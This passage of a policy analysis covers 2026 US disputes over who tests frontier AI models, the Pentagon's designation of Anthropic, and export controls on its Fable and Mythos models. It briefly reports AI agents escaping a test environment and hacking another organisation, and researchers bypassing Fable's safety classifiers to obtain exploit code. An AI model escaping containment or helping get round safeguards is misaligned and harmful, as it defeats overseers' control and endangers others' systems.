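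Published figures for CAISI's budget differ, mostly because they include different sources of funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives $10 million a year. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026, adding half of a $10 million government loan to the $10 million that Congress appropriates. IFP also uses $15 million, and estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its AI readiness tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from August, puts the funding at under $15 million and the staff at roughly 30. Britain's AI Security Institute has about three times as many people and a budget of $80 million to $90 million, according to comparisons in Transformer and the Associated Press.

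CAISI also kept losing directors. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, took over, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. His replacement was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term who had since worked at the research nonprofit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

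Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for three weeks, became acting director of CAISI as well. Commerce expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

### Mythos and the value of going first

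In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic gave a limited group of companies access so they could look for flaws in their own products. According to Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 270 bugs with help from Mythos and other AI models.

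If Mozilla is the first to find a flaw in its browser, it can send users a patch, but a criminal or foreign intelligence service that finds the flaw first can use it to break into unpatched computers. Early access to a model like Mythos is therefore valuable apart from anything a tester learns about whether the model is safe to release.

The NSA could use such access for both its jobs, spying on foreign computers and protecting the government's secret systems. By mid-May it was testing Mythos, according to several unnamed people quoted in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. CAISI had tested models for hacking ability before, but the NSA was now a much more powerful rival for that work.

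### May 2026: two homes for testing

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so its agreements now covered all the top American developers. The same day, Politico reported that the White House was considering a government vetting process for new models. Two days later the administration was distancing itself from the idea.

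Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who heads the White House office for cybersecurity policy, instead proposed a testing centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials resisted, according to *The Washington Post*, and its unnamed sources described the conflict between Commerce and the national security aides as a "knife fight".

Within days of announcing the agreements, CAISI deleted the announcement from its website. The White House and Commerce would not explain the deletion on the record. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* cited an unnamed source who said officials had ordered CAISI's staff to take the page down without giving a reason. *The Washington Post* cited "sensitivity" at the White House. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order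 that Trump planned to sign. These accounts are compatible, since the staff may not have heard the reason. If Gold's sources are right, CAISI had publicly claimed work that the White House was about to assign to someone else, though it had not broken any rule.

Officials who spoke publicly also contradicted one another. Kevin Hassett, the president's senior economic adviser, said the White House was studying a process for future AI models "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, played this down, and Hassett later said nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI. Sacks argued that testing American models missed the point, because Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. He thought the government should spend that time securing its own systems. Exporters of cameras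 and encryption had made the same argument from foreign availability.

Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May, with the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft invited to watch. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

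Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, blame last-minute calls to the president. They describe one call, from Sacks, who reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review would become a licence in all but name. An unnamed official said Sacks had "derailed" the order without telling anyone beforehand. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged the president to make testing mandatory. Another group of his allies, reportedly including Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted the order signed.

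The officials arguing about AI had no escalation procedure like the one for export licences, so someone outside the negotiations could undo weeks of work by reaching the president at the right moment.

### The case for the NSA and the case for Commerce

NSA staff break into well-defended computers as part of their job, so they can judge whether an attack that a model proposes would work on a real target. They also know about flaws and methods that nobody has published, which helps in testing because a model may do well on a public test only because it read the answers in training. If CAISI asks a model to find a flaw that a researcher described online last year, the model may succeed only because it remembers the description. The NSA could instead test the model on a flaw that no one outside the agency knows about.

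Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA early access to the most capable hacking tools. The agency would need to see what such a model could do before foreign hackers had anything similar. Some tests also require access to secrets. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. He was arguing for a stronger CAISI, but his example supports the case for NSA testing at least as much.

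The best argument for Commerce is that hacking is only one of the dangers. AI companies also worry that a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and Uren points out that the NSA does not specialise in those. CAISI already had the agreements with companies and a full-time staff for this work. Some of Gold's unnamed sources thought that it was the only agency properly staffed for testing, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate matters. A hospital deciding whether to trust a new model could read a public CAISI report, but its staff could not read a classified one without a clearance.

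The NSA also has an old conflict of interest. Because it hacks foreign computers, it may benefit if a flaw stays unpatched, and a company whose model finds thousands of flaws might wonder whether the NSA would tell it about all of them. No evidence has emerged that the NSA withheld anything in 2026, but companies that remember Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator with a probable back door, have some reason to ask.

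Commerce has its own conflict of interest because its main mission is to promote American business. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department for that reason. CAISI's advantage in staff was also less secure than it looked. In July Transformer listed the well-known researcher Paul Christiano as CAISI's head of AI safety, but by August Gold described him as a former adviser.

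Uren concluded that the intelligence agencies should help assess models but not control the whole process, and Himes likewise wanted Commerce to have a role. They are probably right, because the NSA is better placed to run secret tests of hacking ability and CAISI to run most of the others. But the officials were also fighting over who deals with the companies and who decides what to publish, and dividing up the tests does not settle either question.

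### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the government's own defences against hackers. Section 3 deals with testing and gives different officials quite different roles:

| Task in section 3 | Who carries it out | Whom they consult |
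|---|---|---|
| Develop secret tests of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework with AI developers | Treasury; Defense, through the NSA's director; Homeland Security, through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA | The White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the president's science assistant; Commerce, through NIST's director |
| Determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director | The national cyber director; the science assistant; CISA's director; other Defense officials as appropriate |

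Commerce, which had been doing the testing, therefore has only a right to be consulted about the tests and the framework. It has no such right on the threshold, because the second list omits NIST's director. The order never mentions CAISI. Under the 1989 memorandum on encryption standards, NIST kept the formal authority while the NSA gained a practical veto, but in 2026 the NSA received the formal authority as well.

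The intelligence director, under whom Cairncross had wanted to put the testing centre, has no named role in section 3 either. Treasury's leading role is more surprising. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who had seen a leaked draft, could not see why Treasury would run the order's separate clearinghouse for software flaws, and suggested the choice reflected Bessent's influence over AI policy after Mythos.

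The definition of a covered frontier model depends entirely on "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a dangerous virus would fall outside section 3, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The wording also leaves it slightly unclear whether the NSA's director only sets the threshold or also decides whether a particular model has crossed it.

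A company that finished a powerful model in August 2026 and wanted to use the framework could do the following:

1. It asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". If the partners are due to get it on 1 October, the government could start at the beginning of September.
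3. It works with the government to choose those partners, which might include a bank or an electricity company that wants to find and fix its own flaws before everyone else has the model.
4. It releases the model to the public whenever it likes.

So the 30 days is a maximum, and it ends when the partners get access rather than at the public release. The leaked draft from May had allowed 90 days. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, had pointed out that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day review would put about six models under review at any time, and a 30-day review about two. The shorter period is easier on the companies and on a small staff of testers, but it gives the testers less time to find problems.

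The company can refuse at any step. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But this disclaimer limits only that section, and section 5 preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. Later in June, Commerce used one of those powers, export control, to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A company deciding that summer whether to volunteer would have known this, which gives some support to the worry Sacks had reportedly raised.

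According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. The report also notes that the order provided no new money. Treasury's 2027 budget had not specifically asked for funds for the clearinghouse it was supposed to lead.

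Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA therefore had to judge how dangerous new models were while its employees had been told to use them. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated reactors.

### Reports stop, reviews continue

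The week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the newspaper's account, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was to keep testing and sharing its results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Gold's sources said the White House had also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

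The halt was only partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) released a report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model was probably the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release on 16 June. Overall it performed about as well as an OpenAI model from December 2025, and at hacking about as well as an Anthropic model from February 2026.

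These comparisons put Z.ai roughly six months behind the American companies overall and four months behind in hacking, although both had stronger models by June. CAISI measures the difference on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves half of a set of equally hard tasks would solve about 91% of them if it gained 400 points. The report also warned that users who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards. All this was useful evidence for Sacks's claim that Chinese models would soon catch up, but the public had stopped getting such evidence about American models.

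CAISI had little visible effect on the companies' own safety documents either. Transformer found that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and its public version, Fable, listed several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. This may be partly because CAISI was not allowed to talk about its work, but it also had far fewer testers. Transformer reported that CAISI had only a marginal role in the June export order, although it seems to have tested one of the models days earlier.

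In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked another organisation's system. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. The June order would not have helped much, because it ties government access to a planned release, and OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was still testing them. The incidents brought CAISI more attention from Congress. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why CAISI had no permanent director, and members of Congress also asked why it had stopped publishing its reports.

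The testing framework was due by 1 August. Gold reported in August that the companies were still confused about which models it covered. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published it. He could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question matters to the British institute, whose testers depend on early access to American models. Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in his title, despite the disclaimer in the order.

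Some voluntary reviews were nevertheless taking place. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Commerce managed them and had used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The order's wording allows this, even though the order reduced Commerce to a consultant, because Section 3 has developers give access to "the Federal Government" without specifying which office receives the model.

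The most likely explanation is that CAISI already had testers and agreements with the companies, while the other agencies had only sixty days to build something new. If Curi's sources are right, the NSA had authority over a process that another department's staff carried out, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its bombs. But because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check how much of the work CAISI does or whether the NSA can overrule it.

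### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary safety accord, under which they would largely police themselves. He also issued an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and CAISI soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

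On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and Wiles. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. That list may be incomplete, but it includes nobody from Commerce. Reports differ on who shares the lead. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) has Ferguson heading it with Clayton, while Curi calls Kupor a co-chair.

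The task force has 120 days to do its work. If the period began with the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027. Kupor told Curi that AI regulation might end up divided among several agencies, but that it was too early to know. He also warned against locking in rules that would soon be out of date.

Its members and the officials around them disagree about how much oversight there should be. Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, while Michael and Sacks are wary of anything that might slow development. Clayton's appointment moved the coordination of AI policy to the intelligence director. In May, Cairncross had wanted to put that official in charge of testing. Coordinating policy is separate from testing models, however, and no report describes the reviews themselves moving to Clayton's office.

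Cairncross seems to have gained influence over testing by another route. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to him and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives two explanations from unnamed officials. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier.

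Commerce's version suggests the move was Lutnick's own idea, which is hard to reconcile with reports from May that his officials were fighting the White House over testing. An April invitation could have come before the fight, or Lutnick may have wanted to share the centre to avoid losing it. Either official could also have been trying to make his own side look better.

On 8 November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worried that political appointees might alter or bury test results to please the industry. Others thought a small centre would get more attention, and perhaps more money, if it worked closer to the president.

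Either could happen, but an informal arrangement is particularly hard to check. If a tester at NIST finds that a model can help make a nerve agent, and a White House official asks her to soften the report, she has no published procedure for appealing. Congress would have trouble finding out, because officially she still works for Raman.

Congress could settle some of this by writing the centre into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would do so and raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most House budget rules allowed. It would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million and let the centre license private auditors of AI models, but it had not been formally introduced by July. Neither bill would necessarily decide whether the NSA or Commerce has the final say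 over a model that both have tested.

The government's documents currently differ on who tests frontier AI models. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists the centre as the industry's main contact, and says it leads unclassified tests for national security risks, including hacking and biological and chemical weapons. The centre is also supposed to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. The June order gives classified tests of hacking ability to three other departments. A model that is good at hacking therefore falls under both kinds of testing, and no public document sets out what happens if the testers disagree.

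By early December CAISSI was publishing again, at least about methods. NIST had released recommended practices for handling incidents during model training and testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents had escaped. It was also seeking comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon. Both documents are voluntary. Comments on the draft close on 22 February 2027, about three weeks after the task force is due to finish if its 120 days began on 4 October.

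## Export controls and procurement bans used against an AI developer in 2026

In 2026 no federal law gave an agency the power to approve or block the release of an AI model, and the June executive order left testing voluntary. But twice that year officials acted against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, under laws that Congress had written for other purposes. In March the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used laws meant to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems. In June the Commerce Department used export controls.

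### A contract dispute at the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means weapons that kill without a human decision. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Much of what is publicly known about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

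Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what was possible. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, replied that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, later said Anthropic had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander would understandably dislike that, but a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

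On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implied that the government could not do without it.

Anthropic refused. In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies with no part in the dispute complied within days. The housing finance regulator stopped using Anthropic's products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude.

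The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and stopped Anthropic from supplying products for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. The Justice Department later told the court that defence contractors could still use Claude for their other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter. He emailed Amodei that day about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

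After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the NSA and NASA began using it, according to press reports that the court cited, and the White House budget office started writing protocols so that other agencies could use it too. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was therefore using the newest model from a company it had called an unacceptable threat.

The California judge, Rita Lin, took this as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. Her inference is persuasive but not conclusive, because an NSA analyst who runs Mythos on a separate computer to look for software flaws takes a smaller risk than a unit that relies on Claude during an operation. But the government gave the court no evidence to explain the difference.

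### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, and the government did not rebut it. Once a model is on the department's systems, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down, and the department tests each new model before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model, and argued instead that it could no longer trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

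On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and that they had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused the supply-chain law. The department remained free to choose another AI supplier.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines the risk more broadly, as sabotage or manipulation by "any person". In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.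 United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that the department could have just stopped buying Claude, and objected to a damaging label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries, Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists retired military officers and employees of rivals OpenAI and Google among Anthropic's supporters in court. Anthropic lost by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's job, and that Hegseth had broken neither the 2018 law nor the Constitution. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's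 view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

Both rulings can be in effect at once. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but the government can't use the dispute to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies or from contractors' other business. But the courts disagree about whether officials violated the Constitution.

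In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words showed what threats it had in mind. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November. In an article that day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that they would agree to. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, a fairly small number to base a prediction on.

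### The export letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

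The Commerce Department can send a company a private letter requiring a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person in the world.

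It also covered foreigners inside the United States, through the deemed-export rule. If someone at an American company's Seattle office gives the plans for a controlled product to a Brazilian engineer working there on a visa, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The rule does not apply to U.S. citizens or permanent residents.

Anthropic therefore had to cut off every foreign customer and some of its own staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that the letter gave no details of the danger.

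The cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little reason to raise a false alarm.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks said the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the control was nearly pointless, because hackers abroad could get the same help from foreign models.

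Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. The government also had a reason to be careful, because Fable has Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards, and officials may not have known at first how broadly the technique worked. A broader bypass might have given those abilities to anyone with an account. But that risk would justify a short pause for all users better than a rule about foreigners, since an American criminal could use the same technique.

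Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 without a licence, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

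Some of the damage may last longer. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls push buyers towards foreign products, even inferior ones. A German company that lost access to Fable on a Friday evening, for example, would have good reason to keep a second supplier.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model runs in a data centre and only the answer goes to Toronto. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay on the server, so the user never gets a copy of the model. Clinton's 1996 encryption order treated posting code on a public website as an export, but in that case a foreigner who downloaded the code did get a copy of it.

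Commerce could argue that the weights are controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this the argument that best fits export law. But a control on that basis would cover only people with access to the weights, mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, and some of them might be the researchers needed to fix the problem.

It could also argue that some of a model's answers are exports. The rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that they would help someone make.

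Commerce might instead point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of an ordinary program does not count as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter more for an AI model.

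Commerce's past guidance is also a problem for it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its licensing office said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the office's website in June. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked that power.

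Rozenshtein called the legal framework "plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text made the government's case look weaker. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off a user in Canada. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology, but Commerce would still have to show that somebody was exporting it. Commerce's position seems reasonable as applied to employees who handle the weights, but weak as applied to ordinary customers.

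Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked what legal authority and technical tests he had relied on, how Anthropic could regain access, and whether other companies could face the same treatment (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington to overturn the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export law and that a model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on whether using a hosted model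 is an export, so Commerce could try the same approach again.

### GPT-5.6 and the licensing argument

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the control on Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, a company that is evidently OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were and called the limited launch a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks. The government later cleared the model for wider release, but no public document explains what officials checked.

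In line with the June executive order, the government holds that companies take part in such reviews voluntarily. Critics think it introduced licensing anyway. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complained that ten days after choosing a voluntary system, the administration turned to export control, "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

The critics are right about Fable and Mythos. Anthropic needed a licence, faced penalties if it acted without one, and had to wait for Commerce to approve a list of users. The requirement formally covered only foreigners, but in practice it kept everyone outside the company from using either model for two weeks.

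GPT-5.6 is a harder case because OpenAI could legally have refused. But if Sacks's account is accurate, two weeks earlier Anthropic had turned down a request about Fable and then received Lutnick's letter. OpenAI's managers would have known this even if no official mentioned it.

They may also have agreed for their own reasons, such as giving other companies time to fix flaws, as Anthropic had done with its first Mythos model. The government reportedly did not plan to put export controls on other models with similar hacking abilities, so the threat may have been smaller than it looked.

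The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the licensing argument. Officials can delay a model if they are worried enough about it, and companies have to plan for that, but not every frontier model needs permission before release.

An informal system can be harder on a company than a licensing law. An Oregon firm that wants to sell thermal cameras abroad can read the rules, and it is given reasons if it is refused a licence. The letter Anthropic received did not specify what the company had to fix. Anthropic could have applied for an export licence, but the ninety-day procedure is slow for a product that competitors may overtake in a few months.

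Anthropic does not object to government control in principle. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. When the controls ended, the company promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, computing power for testing, and faster warnings about bypasses. It said these promises built on existing work. No public document lists them as a condition of lifting the controls, but given the timing, they may have been one.

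### Turf, politics and contracts

Turf conflict between agencies explains little of this. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic began as a contract dispute over whether a supplier could limit how the military used its product. No other agency claimed the authority to decide that. The NSA's use of Mythos shows that officials in one department wanted different things from the same company, but the NSA was not challenging Hegseth's authority over contracts.

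Politics better explains how far the ban spread. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and a housing regulator stopped using Claude although it had no military reason to. Lin's finding of retaliation supports this explanation, although the court majority in Washington saw no constitutional violation in the designation it reviewed.

The motives behind the June letter are less clear. Retaliation is possible, since Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, and no other company received a similar order. But Amazon's report was real, and Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be unusual if the aim were to punish the company.

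Turf conflict may also have played a role. The executive order had just reduced Commerce's role in testing to consultation, and the letter showed that Lutnick could still take a frontier model off the market. But no source reports that he had this in mind.

Whatever the motive, Commerce's letter to Anthropic created an overlap with the NSA's role. If a new model fell below the threshold that the NSA's director sets under the June order, Commerce could still send its developer a similar letter, and the order has no procedure for settling the disagreement.

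## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table covers eleven American disputes over dual-use technology, some of them still open. Of those that have ended, the shortest took 18 days and the longest about thirty years. Each length runs from the first clear disagreement to the decision that ended the dispute, though a historian could reasonably pick other dates for several of them. The table leaves out the Pentagon's ban on Claude because no other agency claimed the right to make that decision.

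| Dispute | First holder of authority | Holder of expertise | Who could veto | Left uncovered | What settled it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of nuclear weapons | Army, then the AEC | AEC laboratories, later the armed services too | Only the president | No clear gap | Presidents' orders, a few weapons at a time | 19 years (1947–67) |
| Missing uranium at Apollo | AEC for the uranium, FBI for theft | AEC, and the CIA for foreign evidence | CIA and FBI, over what GAO could publish | A possible theft | Nothing | Open since 1965 |
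| Fuel for Tarapur | NRC | NRC on safeguards, State on diplomacy | Both chambers of Congress together | Fuel already in India | The president, then a Senate vote | 4 months (1980) |
| Civilian encryption standards | NBS, later NIST | NSA | NSA in practice, from 1989 | Public-key methods, until 1994 | Congress in 1987, scandal in 2013 | 30 years (1984–2014) |
| Encryption exports | State | NSA | State, on the NSA's advice | Encryption sold at home | Industry, foreign competition and Congress | 8 years (1992–2000) |
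| Satellite imagery | Commerce, through NOAA | Defense and the intelligence agencies | Defense and State, over conditions | Foreign satellites | A rule based on foreign availability | 28 years (1992–2020) |
| Communications satellites | State | Manufacturers and Defense | Congress, by statute | Satellites without American parts | Scandal, then Congress | 22 years (1992–2014) |
| Engineered farm animals | FDA | FDA and USDA | FDA, by not publishing the agreement | Engineered pets | FDA's refusal and a new president | Months (2020–21) |
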